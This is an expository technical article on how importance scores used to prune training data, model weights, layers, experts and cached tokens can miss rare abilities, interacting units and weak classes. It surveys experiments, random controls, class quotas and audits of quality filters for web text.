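# What importance scores miss when training data, weights, layers, experts and tokens are discarded

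## How importance scores choose what to discard

An importance score is a number that engineers compute for each removable unit of a machine learning system so they can rank the units and discard the lowest-scoring ones. A unit may be a training example, a single weight, a layer, a specialised subnetwork, or the stored record of a word that a language model has already processed. Discarding units makes large models cheaper to train, store and run. Pruning means removing units from a trained model.

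Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, used the second derivative of a network's error to estimate how much each weight contributed. According to *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), researchers later found that a weight's size alone also worked well, provided that they trained the network further after removing weights. That further training costs too much for large language models, so researchers have shifted their attention to methods that need only a small sample of text.

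An importance score captures only some of the effects of a removal. A model can therefore keep its headline accuracy but lose something nobody measured, such as an ability, a language, an instruction or its refusal of harmful requests. The score's choice of what to remove may have caused such a loss, or any removal of that size may have done so.

### The common procedure

An engineer chooses a kind of unit to remove and scores each one on calibration data, a sample of inputs set aside for scoring. The engineer then removes the lowest-scoring units until the system fits a budget, and checks the result on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Some pipelines add recovery training, which is meant to restore what the cut damaged. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) applies the scoring and cutting steps to written chains of reasoning, where the units are words or reasoning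 steps. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar process for choosing training data, in which a utility function gives each example a number and a selection mechanism uses that number to keep or drop the example.

The calibration sample is usually small. Xu, Xing and colleagues note in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) that pruning can remove 50 to 60% of a language model's weights based on as few as 128 to 256 text sequences. Their own experiments used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, which together are about as long as two novels.

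### Where the units sit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, which is one reason a model can often keep working with a piece missing. The weights are the numbers inside these parts that training adjusts.

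In a mixture-of-experts model, many parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of the single one. A small network called the router rates the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest ratings run. For a token vector x the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the selected experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the router's rating of it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight of them per token. Memory still has to hold all 128, and that is the cost that expert pruning cuts.

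Attention uses two vectors from every earlier token, a key that determines how strongly later tokens draw on it and a value that holds the information they draw. The model stores both in its key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with the text. Eviction permanently deletes a token's entry from the cache.

Dataset builders discard training examples before the model is trained. Engineers prune weights, layers and experts from the finished model once, for all users. Developers who merge several fine-tuned models into one often drop the smallest changes from each model's task vector (its weights minus the weights of the model it was fine-tuned from). Serving software discards cache entries last, while the model processes or generates text, and ranks them again for each text.

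### Five blind spots

A blind spot is an effect of removal that a score cannot reflect because of its inputs or its formula. The simplest case is an ability that the calibration data never exercises. If the data contains only English prose, a weight that matters only for Python code ranks low. Xu and colleagues used a method called SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model. They measured retention, the pruned model's result divided by the original's on the same test. Calibration on C4, a standard collection of web text, gave 60.7% retention on general language tasks and 0.4% on code. An equal mixture of general, commonsense, code and mathematical text gave 59.7% and 52.3% with the same share of weights removed, so most of the code loss was avoidable. The ranking was not the only cause of that loss, because SparseGPT also uses the calibration text to adjust the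 surviving weights. With Wanda, which ranks weights but does not adjust the survivors, the same change of text raised code retention from 1.3% to 14.7%.

Averaging can hide the effect of rare inputs even when the sample includes them. If a model completely loses a behaviour it needs on 0.1% of inputs, its average accuracy falls by 0.1 points, which is less than the noise in most benchmarks. Averaging distorts importance scores in the same way. If removing a unit raises the error by 2.0 on one input in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 0.002. A unit that contributes a dispensable 0.01 on every input scores five times as high. Enlarging the sample does not help, because the proportion of rare inputs stays the same. They need to be weighted more heavily or scored separately.

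Many importance scores use size as a proxy for function, but the two can differ. A weight of 0.01 that multiplies an input of 1,000 changes the result by 10, while a weight of 1 that multiplies an input of 0.1 changes it by 0.1, yet a ranking by weight size discards the smaller weight first. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed 40 of the 336 attention heads from a small reasoning model that had solved 63% of a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to roughly half its original level when Mishra ranked the heads by how much removing each one damaged the model's written reasoning, and to 1.2% when Mishra ranked them by weight size.

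Even a score that measures real damage usually measures it one unit at a time, while the removal takes many units together. For two units the damage is

D(u and v) = D(u) + D(v) + I(u, v)

where I is the interaction between them. If u and v back each other up, so that either alone suffices, then D(u) and D(v) are both zero and the interaction is the entire loss of the function. The score ranks both units last, and the engineer removes both. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the same point as a matrix, with single effects on the diagonal and interactions off it, and observes that most methods for pruning whole structures neglect everything off the diagonal.

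Such backups exist in real models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how GPT-2-small, an early language model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute most to predicting "Mary". When the researchers removed all three, the model's margin in favour of the right name changed by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. When they removed the backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. The paper also proves that measuring units one at a time in the intact model can give identical results for a dormant backup and a unit that does nothing.

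Removing units together can also do more harm than their single scores add up to. In Mishra's tests on 50 groups of 100 neurons, the effects of removing single neurons added up to a negative number in every group, but removing the whole group did harm in 90% of them, so the sum had the wrong sign in those groups. *CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared removing units that had low single scores and strong interactions with removing weakly interacting units of matching score, type and size. Removing the strongly interacting units did more harm in 19 of 20 groups of abilities, by up to 23.7 points. *CoCurve* estimates interactions from the changes that single removals cause, which takes little compute, but removing a perfectly dormant backup causes no change, so its estimated interaction is zero too.

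Finally, importance scores can miss tokens that are needed only later. If the first page of a long document says to reply in Spanish and nothing in the next forty pages draws on that instruction, a score based on recent attention ranks its tokens low, and the cache drops them before the model starts to write. *BellowsKV* (2026) describes two well-known rules based on attention. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that the most recent tokens attend to. Since an evicted token cannot return, *Make Each Token Count* (2026) argues that a retained token should be useful over a stretch of future steps, not just one. *LazyEviction* (2025) found that in reasoning tasks, over 90% of tokens lose attention and later regain it. That figure overstates the danger because it includes any token with a gap of more than one step, while only the minority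 with long gaps are at risk.

### When a loss is silent

A loss goes unnoticed only when the importance score fails to measure it (a blind spot) and the evaluation fails to test for it (an evaluation gap). A team that calibrates on web text will quickly find a collapse in coding ability if it runs a programming test, and can then calibrate again, but it will miss the collapse if it reports only commonsense questions. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, four calibration choices differed by 2.85 points in average commonsense accuracy and by 51.9 points in code retention. An evaluation gap without a blind spot is less dangerous, because the score has already counted the effect and the engineer has had a chance to protect the units concerned.

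The most common gap comes from the format of the test. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to give the right option a higher probability than the others, while a generative test requires it to write out an answer, such as a worked solution or a program, and an early wrong token can spoil everything after it. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions in both formats, before and after removing half its weights with Wanda. They kept only the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. For 12% of the English questions, 39% of the Swahili ones and 50% of the Bengali ones, the pruned model could still pick the right answer but could no longer write it.

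In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked only a few places too low, with a median rank of 3.5 among all possible next tokens. A model that always picks the likeliest token writes only the one ranked first. On a subset of questions, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share answered correctly at least once in ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The knowledge was mostly still there, but a user who asks once still gets the wrong answer in these cases.

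The gap between multiple-choice and written answers is wider still for experts. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, removed a quarter of the experts from three models and replaced each with its average output. The models kept 92 to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5 to 65% of their score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0 to 17% on code. For layers, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer can cause a sharp drop in written mathematics and code, while classification scores are comparatively robust. Multiple-choice tests can also hide which method is better. In *REAP the Experts* (2025), merging and pruning experts both gave models that were accurate on multiple-choice questions, but pruning was clearly better when the models had to write their answers.

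An average can also mislead within a single format. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) found that when tokens are pruned in models that read images, newly correct answers can hide more than half of the accuracy lost on questions the model previously got right.

### The random control

A pruned model may lose an ability because the importance score was wrong about which units mattered, or because removing any set of that many units would have destroyed the ability. To tell these apart, researchers remove the same number of units at random from the original model and run the same tests. The drop in performance from the original model to this random control is the damage done by removing that many units without a score. The difference between the random control and the model pruned by score is the score's effect, which is negative if the scored model does worse.

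Gong and colleagues used random removal as a control in the *CoCurve* experiments. They removed 30% of Mistral-Small-24B, which originally averaged 66.7% over twelve tasks. Random removal lowered the average to 47.8%. Four established scores did worse: weight size (44.7%), Wanda-sp (44.4%), SlimGPT (42.6%) and FLAP (30.0%). Three scores did better, with *CoCurve* highest at 52.9%. About half of FLAP's 36.7-point loss came from its choice of units, which a comparison with the original model alone would not reveal. The researchers then gave the randomly pruned model and four of the scored models the same brief recovery training. All five ended between 60.5% and 62.3%, with the randomly pruned model at 61.0%. The control therefore has to go through every later step that the scored model goes through.

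Older results on image networks look contradictory. *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning* (2020) found random removal much worse than the standard scores. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) found that different scores performed similarly, but it tested a narrower decision, because it set the number of channels to keep in each layer at random and used the scores only to choose channels within a layer.

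Comparing a score with random removal is most informative when the test measures the ability that was lost, since a score can beat chance on average and do no better than chance on Swahili. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that medical imaging models generally lost performance earlier and more severely on rare diseases than on common ones. This happened under every pruning method tested, including random pruning, which suggests that removal itself is the main cause, though the severity varied with the method. A score may also tie with random removal because removal does little damage, in which case almost any ranking looks good. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) ran a causal audit of whether routing statistics predict which experts matter. They found that one model could lose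 seven of the eight experts active on a token, at any one of the early and middle layers they tested, with little average damage.

### The case for scores

There are usually too many possible removals to measure them all. A computer can try all 70 ways to keep 4 of 8 experts in a layer, but there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to keep 64 of 128. Even if only pairs are counted, there are 294,528 among the 768 units that *CoCurve* considers in an 8-billion-parameter model. Importance scores avoid testing these combinations by giving each unit one number, often from a single pass over the calibration data.

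Importance scores can work very well. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) removed half the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. When the experts were removed at random, accuracy fell to 0%. When they were chosen by REAP, which scores an expert by the size of its output when the router uses it, accuracy was 94.7%, against 96.4% for the full model. Much of what is removed is redundant for the task. A larger model lost three quarters of its experts and, after the remaining weights were adjusted, kept 97% of its result on the same test. In both cases the calibration data was also mathematical, so these figures show how well a score can work when the engineer knows in advance what the model is for.

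Exact search does not guarantee a better outcome either. Mixtral-8x7B has only eight experts per layer, so Markovic-Voronov and colleagues could include a method that tries every subset in each layer and keeps the one that best reproduces the layer's output on the calibration data. With half the experts removed, the model scored 12.0% on GSM8K using that search and 11.5% using REAP, compared with 47.6% for the full model.

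## Pruning training images by difficulty

To prune a collection of labelled images, an engineer trains a preliminary model on the whole collection, scores each image by how that model handled it, and trains a new model on the images that are kept. Most experiments use a few standard collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, CIFAR-100 has 50,000 in 100 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million in 1,000 classes.

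The best-known scores are meant to measure how difficult an image is. A model that already recognises planes against a clear sky gains little from another such image, so the engineer drops it and keeps the harder ones. This often preserves average accuracy. But some classes are harder than others, and the scores don't account for this.

### Four difficulty scores

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count how often a model loses an image it had learned. Let aᵢ(t) be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly the t-th time it meets the image in training, and 0 if it does not. The forgetting score is

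F(i) = the number of times t at which aᵢ(t) = 1 and aᵢ(t+1) = 0

Pruning first removes the images that the model learns and never forgets, which score zero, and keeps those it never learns, which count as forgotten infinitely often. In CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the images scored zero in all five training runs. In MNIST, an easier collection of handwritten digits, 91.7% did.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, propose two scores that need only the first few epochs, or passes through the training data. EL2N is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the label:

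EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) lists the probability of each class for image x, y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and E is an average over several training runs. With three classes, if the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the score is 0.12. If it gives the labelled class 0.2 and the others 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 1.07.

GraNd is the average size of the gradient, the change in the weights that the image calls for:

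GraNd(x, y) = E ‖∇ℓ(p(x), y)‖₂

where ℓ is the training loss and ∇ its gradient with respect to the weights. Paul and colleagues prove that, at a single training step, removing an image changes the speed at which the loss falls on any other image by at most a constant times this norm. A small norm therefore guarantees a small influence at that step. A large one guarantees nothing, because the gradients of different images can cancel. EL2N approximates GraNd after a few epochs and proved the better guide to pruning. With EL2N, the researchers dropped half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. Both scores treat an image as useless if the model gets it nearly right early on.

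Dynamic Uncertainty, from He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, follows the probability that the model gives to the correct label throughout training:

Uₖ(x) = the standard deviation of P(y | x) over the J epochs from epoch k

U(x) = the average of Uₖ(x) over the whole of training

The researchers used J = 10 and kept the images with the highest U. An image has a low U if its probability hardly changes, whether it stays high or low. Images whose probability stays low are often wrongly labelled, such as a cowboy boot labelled "buckle", and a model gains nothing by memorising them. EL2N, by contrast, removes only easy images.

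None of the four formulas includes the size of a class or of any group within it. They use the label only to measure how wrong the model is about that one image. All the images are then ranked together, and each class keeps only those above a shared cut-off. An image's score does not change as others in its class are removed, so the last image left in a class has no more protection than the first.

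Pruning by difficulty can do harm because the spread of scores differs between classes. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, plotted the scores for each ImageNet class and found that in many classes most images score very low, while in others most score very high. Pruning by any of the scores they tested made the class sizes less equal, whether they removed the easy images or the hard ones, but random pruning did not.

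### The DRoP experiments

Researchers already knew that pruning a network's weights can widen the accuracy gaps between classes. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, asked whether pruning the training data does the same. They tested the four scores above, random pruning, and CoreSet, which picks images that together cover the range of the data. For the main comparisons, they trained four standard image networks, with three runs of each: VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes) and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

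Besides average accuracy, they measured worst-class accuracy (the accuracy on the class the model handles worst), the gap between the best and worst classes, and the standard deviation across classes. Each cell below gives average accuracy followed by worst-class accuracy, in percent, for one of three shares of images kept. The last row uses a repair explained later in this section.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 30% | TinyImageNet, 80% | TinyImageNet, 50% | TinyImageNet, 30% |
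|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.2 / 33.0 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 59.1 / 24.7 | 59.7 / 17.3 | 53.6 / 10.0 | 47.8 / 8.7 |
| GraNd | 69.3 / 39.0 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 | 60.0 / 15.8 | 48.7 / 12.4 | 30.4 / 1.0 |
| Forgetting | 69.4 / 33.3 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 56.1 / 26.3 | 60.2 / 15.2 | 48.1 / 9.5 | 25.9 / 1.0 |
| Random with class quotas | 68.0 / 40.3 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 57.2 / 34.3 | 58.1 / 16.9 | 51.3 / 20.0 | 45.8 / 16.2 |

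With all the images, the models reached 70.0 / 35.8 on CIFAR-100 and 61.6 / 17.8 on TinyImageNet.

Random pruning is the control. Dropping half of CIFAR-100 at random lowered the worst class's accuracy by 5.7 points, while pruning with GraNd and Forgetting lowered it by 4.1 and 1.8. At that level the loss comes from having fewer images, and the scores reduce it slightly. At 30% the scores themselves can do damage. GraNd left the worst class of CIFAR-100 at half the random control's accuracy, and on TinyImageNet both scores brought the worst class down to 1.0%. Small differences in the table mean little because the researchers set aside half of each test set for other purposes. That leaves about 50 test images per class on CIFAR-100, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two points in a single run.

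Dynamic Uncertainty arguably had the best average accuracy of all the methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it did very badly on every measure of class differences. When Vysogorets and colleagues kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it left some classes with no images, whereas an even split would have left 50 in each. A model cannot learn to name the missing classes, but this has little effect on average accuracy. If a class with 35.8% accuracy falls to zero, the average over 100 classes drops by only 0.36 points.

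Even the good average accuracy depends on the set-up. In experiments by He and colleagues, using a score to discard half of ImageNet gave 77.6% accuracy, against 74.5% with random pruning. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNSEEN*, tested the same score, also discarding half the images, and got 66.4%, against 71.1% with random pruning.

EL2N, GraNd and Forgetting did less harm to weak classes because they keep the images that a model gets wrong. A hard class has many of those, so it tends to keep a larger share of its images than an easy class. Forgetting removed the most images from the easy classes, and at low retention it left class sizes more even than EL2N or GraNd did. Dynamic Uncertainty instead removes more images from the classes with low accuracy at low retention. Its formula suggests that this happens because, when a class is so hard that the probability of the right label stays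 low throughout training, its images look just like mislabelled ones.

When Paul and colleagues kept only a small fraction of the images, choosing the hardest, accuracy dropped sharply. They suggested that the hardest images alone cover the data poorly and probably leave out whole subpopulations.

### A worked example with two classes

If these scores already favour hard classes, it is odd that they seldom raise worst-class accuracy above that of the full dataset. Vysogorets and colleagues explain this with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each image is a single number x. The easy class, class 0, follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The hard class, class 1, has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is a threshold t, and it assigns everything above t to the hard class. Its error on each class is

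R₀(t) = Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

R₁(t) = Φ((t − 1) / 1)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

With equal class sizes, the average error is lowest at t = −0.17. The easy class then has an error of 4.8% and the hard class 12.1%, an average of 8.5%. Moving the threshold to the left helps the hard class and hurts the easy one, so the larger of the two errors is smallest where they are equal. That happens where the threshold is the same number of standard deviations from both means:

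(t + 1) / 0.5 = (1 − t) / 1, so t = −1/3

Both distances are then 4/3 standard deviations and both errors are 9.1%. The worst class's error falls by 3.0 points, and the average error rises by 0.6 points.

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it will not find this threshold in balanced data. Changing the class proportions can bring it there. Let φ₀ and φ₁ be the classes' shares of the training data. The average error φ₀R₀ + φ₁R₁ is at its minimum where a small shift of the threshold gains as much on one class as it loses on the other, which means that the two bell curves, weighted by class share, have the same height:

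(φ₀ / σ₀) · exp(−z₀² / 2) = (φ₁ / σ₁) · exp(−z₁² / 2)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations, and z₀ and z₁ are the distances from the threshold to each mean, measured in standard deviations. At t = −1/3 both distances are 4/3, so the exponentials cancel and leave

φ₀ / φ₁ = σ₀ / σ₁ = 1/2

The training data should therefore hold one easy example for every two hard ones. An engineer who starts with 200 of each and wants to keep half should keep 67 easy and 133 hard examples, chosen at random within each class. Vysogorets and colleagues tried this on ten simulated datasets of 400 points, and the average fitted threshold was close to −1/3.

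Picking examples at random matters as much as getting the proportions right. The researchers also analysed a rule, adapted from a method by Sorscher and colleagues, that removes every point within a fixed distance of its class mean, since those points are the most typical. With a distance of 0.5, the rule removes 68% of the easy class and 38% of the hard class. That leaves about 1.9 hard examples for each easy one, close to the ideal ratio, yet the best threshold stays at −0.17.

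This happens because the rule removes only points that the classifier gets right anyway. At t = −0.17 the classifier makes about 10 mistakes on the 200 points in the easy class and 24 on the 200 in the hard class, and all 34 of those points survive pruning. Points misclassified at any other threshold between −0.5 and 0.5 also survive, so pruning changes neither the number of mistakes at each threshold nor which threshold makes the fewest. Random pruning of the easy class also removes two thirds of its points near the boundary, so mistakes on that class count for less and the threshold moves towards it.

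This proof covers only one pruning rule and two normal distributions, so it does not show that GraNd or Forgetting fail for the same reason. The image experiments suggest that they do. When the researchers kept the class proportions that GraNd or Forgetting had produced but chose the images within each class at random, worst-class accuracy was often higher than with the images chosen by score.

### Evidence of little harm

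Sorscher and colleagues reached a milder conclusion about ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50 models on all the images and on 80% of them, then compared accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes. They chose the 80% by EL2N, by a memorisation score (how much a model needs an image in its training set to classify that image correctly), or by distance from the nearest cluster of similar images. With all three methods, class accuracies stayed close to those of the model trained on all the images. The hardest classes lost slightly more accuracy than the others, but the effect was very small.

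Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for other cases. It removed only a fifth of the data, while the serious losses in *DRoP* came at much lower retention. The researchers also set a minimum class size in their ImageNet experiments, probably including this one. Each class kept at least half as many images as equal pruning across classes would have left it. At 80% retention, that minimum is about 520 images per class, so no class could come close to vanishing. They added the minimum because pruning without it gave worse results.

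Mild pruning can improve accuracy on weak classes. According to Vysogorets and colleagues, Pote and colleagues found in 2023 that low-accuracy classes were classified more accurately when EL2N kept 80 to 90% of the images than when the model trained on all of them. The *DRoP* results partly agree. Keeping 80% of the images with GraNd raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 39.0% on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 17.8% to 15.8% on TinyImageNet. A small cut that falls mainly on easy classes may help because it raises the share of images from hard classes while leaving plenty in every class.

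### Class quotas and their cost

The repair that Vysogorets and colleagues propose, also called DRoP, sets a quota for each class and prunes at random within it. The spread of a class is hard to measure in a real network, so they use its error rate as a stand-in. If rₖ is the preliminary model's accuracy on class k, measured on held-out images, and d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, then class k keeps the share

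dₖ = d · (1 − rₖ) / Z

where Z is the average error over the dataset, which makes the total come out right. Take two classes of equal size with errors of 10% and 30%. To keep half the data, the engineer keeps 25% of the first class and 75% of the second. To keep 80%, the formula asks for 40% and 120%. The second class then keeps everything, and the surplus goes to the first, which keeps 60%.

The error rate only approximates the ideal class ratio. In the two-class example, it gives 0.4 easy examples per hard one instead of 0.5. The threshold moves slightly too far, to −0.39, and the errors become 11.1% for the easy class and 8.2% for the hard one. The worst-class error is still lower than the 12.1% under balanced data.

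Training on half of CIFAR-100 with quotas gave a worst-class accuracy of 45.3%, compared with 35.8% for the full dataset and 30.1% for plain random pruning. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% on the full dataset to 63.7%. Plain random pruning scored 64.8%, so most of the drop came from halving the data and 1.1 points came from the quotas. On TinyImageNet, quotas lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points and raised worst-class accuracy from 10.0% to 20.0%. With 30% of the images, quotas still gave much higher worst-class accuracy than plain random pruning, but lower than the full dataset.

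The same quotas helped little when a score chose the images within each class. On half of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class was 30.1% for GraNd with quotas, 15.2 points below random selection with the same quotas. For each class, the two subsets had the same number of images, so the whole difference comes from which images GraNd picked.

An engineer who can train on all the data could instead give hard classes more weight in the loss. One such method raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 5.7 points, while quotas raised it by 9.5 points with half the images. A much larger network started with worst-class accuracy almost ten points higher, and quotas improved that too.

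Quotas can also protect groups within a class. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against forest, so models learn to classify birds by the background and fail on the exceptions. Vysogorets and colleagues found that setting a quota for each combination of bird and background substantially improved accuracy on the group where the model was least accurate. Such quotas require group labels, which the web text used to train language models seldom has.

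### Mislabelled and interdependent images

The scores described so far don't reliably separate hard images from mislabeled ones, because the model does badly on both. Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and found that the mislabeled images were forgotten most. Paul and colleagues got their best results on a heavily pruned CIFAR-10 by leaving out about 500 of the images with the highest EL2N scores, and had to leave out more when they corrupted some of the labels.

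Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, gave 30% of the training images false labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset, then pruned by EL2N and by forgetting. Accuracy collapsed because pruning by either score removed clean images first and mislabeled images last. When they reversed the ranking to remove the hardest images first, accuracy initially rose. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N did about as well as an ideal ranking that removed every mislabeled image before any clean one.

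Discarding the hardest images first is a poor default, however. On ImageNet, where the labels are much cleaner, Sorscher and colleagues found that discarding hard images gave much lower accuracy than discarding easy ones. It would also remove the most images from the classes that a model finds hardest. Dynamic Uncertainty has the same conflict, since the same rule that removes wrong labels can also empty a hard class. Quotas do not resolve the conflict either, because a class with many wrong labels has a high measured error, so the formula would keep more of its images.

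With clean labels, Freese and Theunissen could discard about 40% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of MNIST with hardly any loss. At those levels, however, the two scores beat random pruning by only about two points on CIFAR-10 and by less on MNIST. When they kept only a tiny part of the data, random pruning did better than both scores, and the lowest-scoring images made a better training set than the highest-scoring ones.

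They attribute this to dependence between images, which resembles the interaction between weights or attention heads that can compensate for each other's removal. An ordinary picture of a truck is redundant while hundreds like it remain, but once pruning has removed the others, it may be the only one that shows what a typical truck looks like. The finding also fits a theoretical result by Sorscher and colleagues, who showed for a simple classifier that keeping hard examples works best when data is plentiful and keeping easy ones works best when it is scarce. They saw the same switch with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

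One way to deal with interdependence is to rescore the images as the dataset changes. In *UNSEEN*, Xu and colleagues split the data into four parts, train a model on each, and score every image with models that have not trained on it. They use those scores to select most of the images they want, then train another model on that selection and use it to choose the rest from the remaining images. An image can then score highly because the selection so far contains nothing like it.

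Scoring images with models that were not trained on them also makes the ranking more stable. Under the usual procedure, a simple score based on the model's loss was almost the same, close to zero, for over 90% of CIFAR-10 images, because a model fits its own training images so well. On CIFAR-100, two runs that differed only in random seed gave rankings with a correlation of 0.43. Scoring with models that had not seen the images raised the correlation to 0.92.

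With 30% of CIFAR-100, the method reached 68.5% average accuracy, against 66.3% for random pruning, 48.5% for Forgetting and 35.0% for EL2N. With 30% of ImageNet, its lead over random pruning was only 0.26 points. Xu and colleagues also found that the method prioritized images from the hardest class, and that accuracy varied less between classes than with the simple loss-based score. They did not report worst-class accuracy, which could still have been low.

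## Filtering and selecting text for language models

Developers of language models discard most of the text they collect. Much of the collected text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the training set DCLM-Baseline contains only about 1% of that archive. Developers can rarely set quotas by dialect, region or occupation, because few pages record these details about their authors.

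Developers rank text mainly with two kinds of score. A quality classifier rates a page by how closely it resembles reference text they consider good. An influence score rates a training example by how well its gradient aligns with the gradients of target examples, which represent the abilities the developers want. The reference text and target examples serve as calibration data, and both scores are poor measures of the value of anything missing from them.

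### How a quality classifier scores a page

To build a quality classifier, developers collect reference text, often from Wikipedia, books and news, and a random sample of web pages. They train a small model to tell the two apart, use it to score every page, and keep the highest-scoring fraction. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier would give page x the score

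s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how common such a page is in the reference text and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two, so a page scores highly if it is much more typical of the reference text than of the web.

Suppose that how-to guides make up 10% of the reference text and 5% of the web, while biographies make up 2% of the reference text and 0.1% of the web. A classifier that could distinguish only these types would give the guides a score of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.67 and the biographies a score of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001) = 0.95. The guides are five times as common in the reference text, but a strict cut-off would remove them before the biographies.

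The formula doesn't measure whether a page is true, useful or hard to replace. If the reference text contains no transcripts of everyday speech, a good transcript can score as low as spam.

Some newer filters use ratings instead of reference text. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the developers trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much such ratings depend on style. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, then scored both versions with three classifiers. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a cut-off of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending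 on the classifier. These figures only approximate the effect of style, because the rewriting may also have changed some of the content.

Part of the problem is the ratings that the classifiers learn from. Human raters scored 100 pages chosen from those whose scores had changed most, and their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the language model's.

### Audits of the discarded text

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality classifier OpenAI had used for GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random Common Crawl pages, then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They could match each newspaper to census data on its area.

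Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, though each effect was modest with the others held constant. On a 100-point scale, the average score was 6.9 points lower in a wholly rural county than in a wholly urban one, and 1 point higher for each doubling of local home values. Together, these characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject had a larger effect. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

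The score also agreed poorly with other standards of quality. It did not differ significantly between 9,900 articles from reliable news sources and 7,700 from unreliable ones. Among 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than amateur fan fiction.

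In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of audit to 10.3 million websites that include a page about their creators. They extracted the creator's interests, occupation and location from that page where they could, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Six of the filters assess quality and four identify English.

In one test, researchers removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. Random removal would have taken about 10% from every group, but a classifier modelled on the one used for GPT-3 removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring 10%, the same classifier retained 38% of the pages by news correspondents. A site's subject generally affected quality scores more than its location or whether an individual or an organisation ran it.

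One filter for English was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with East Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a basic check for English. Some pages included a translation alongside the English text, and on others the filters misidentified names of products, people or places as another language. Pages from Asia still scored lowest on all four filters after the researchers controlled for subject. Contrary to expectation, the filters generally favoured individuals over organisations, and a country's GDP had no significant relation to its scores.

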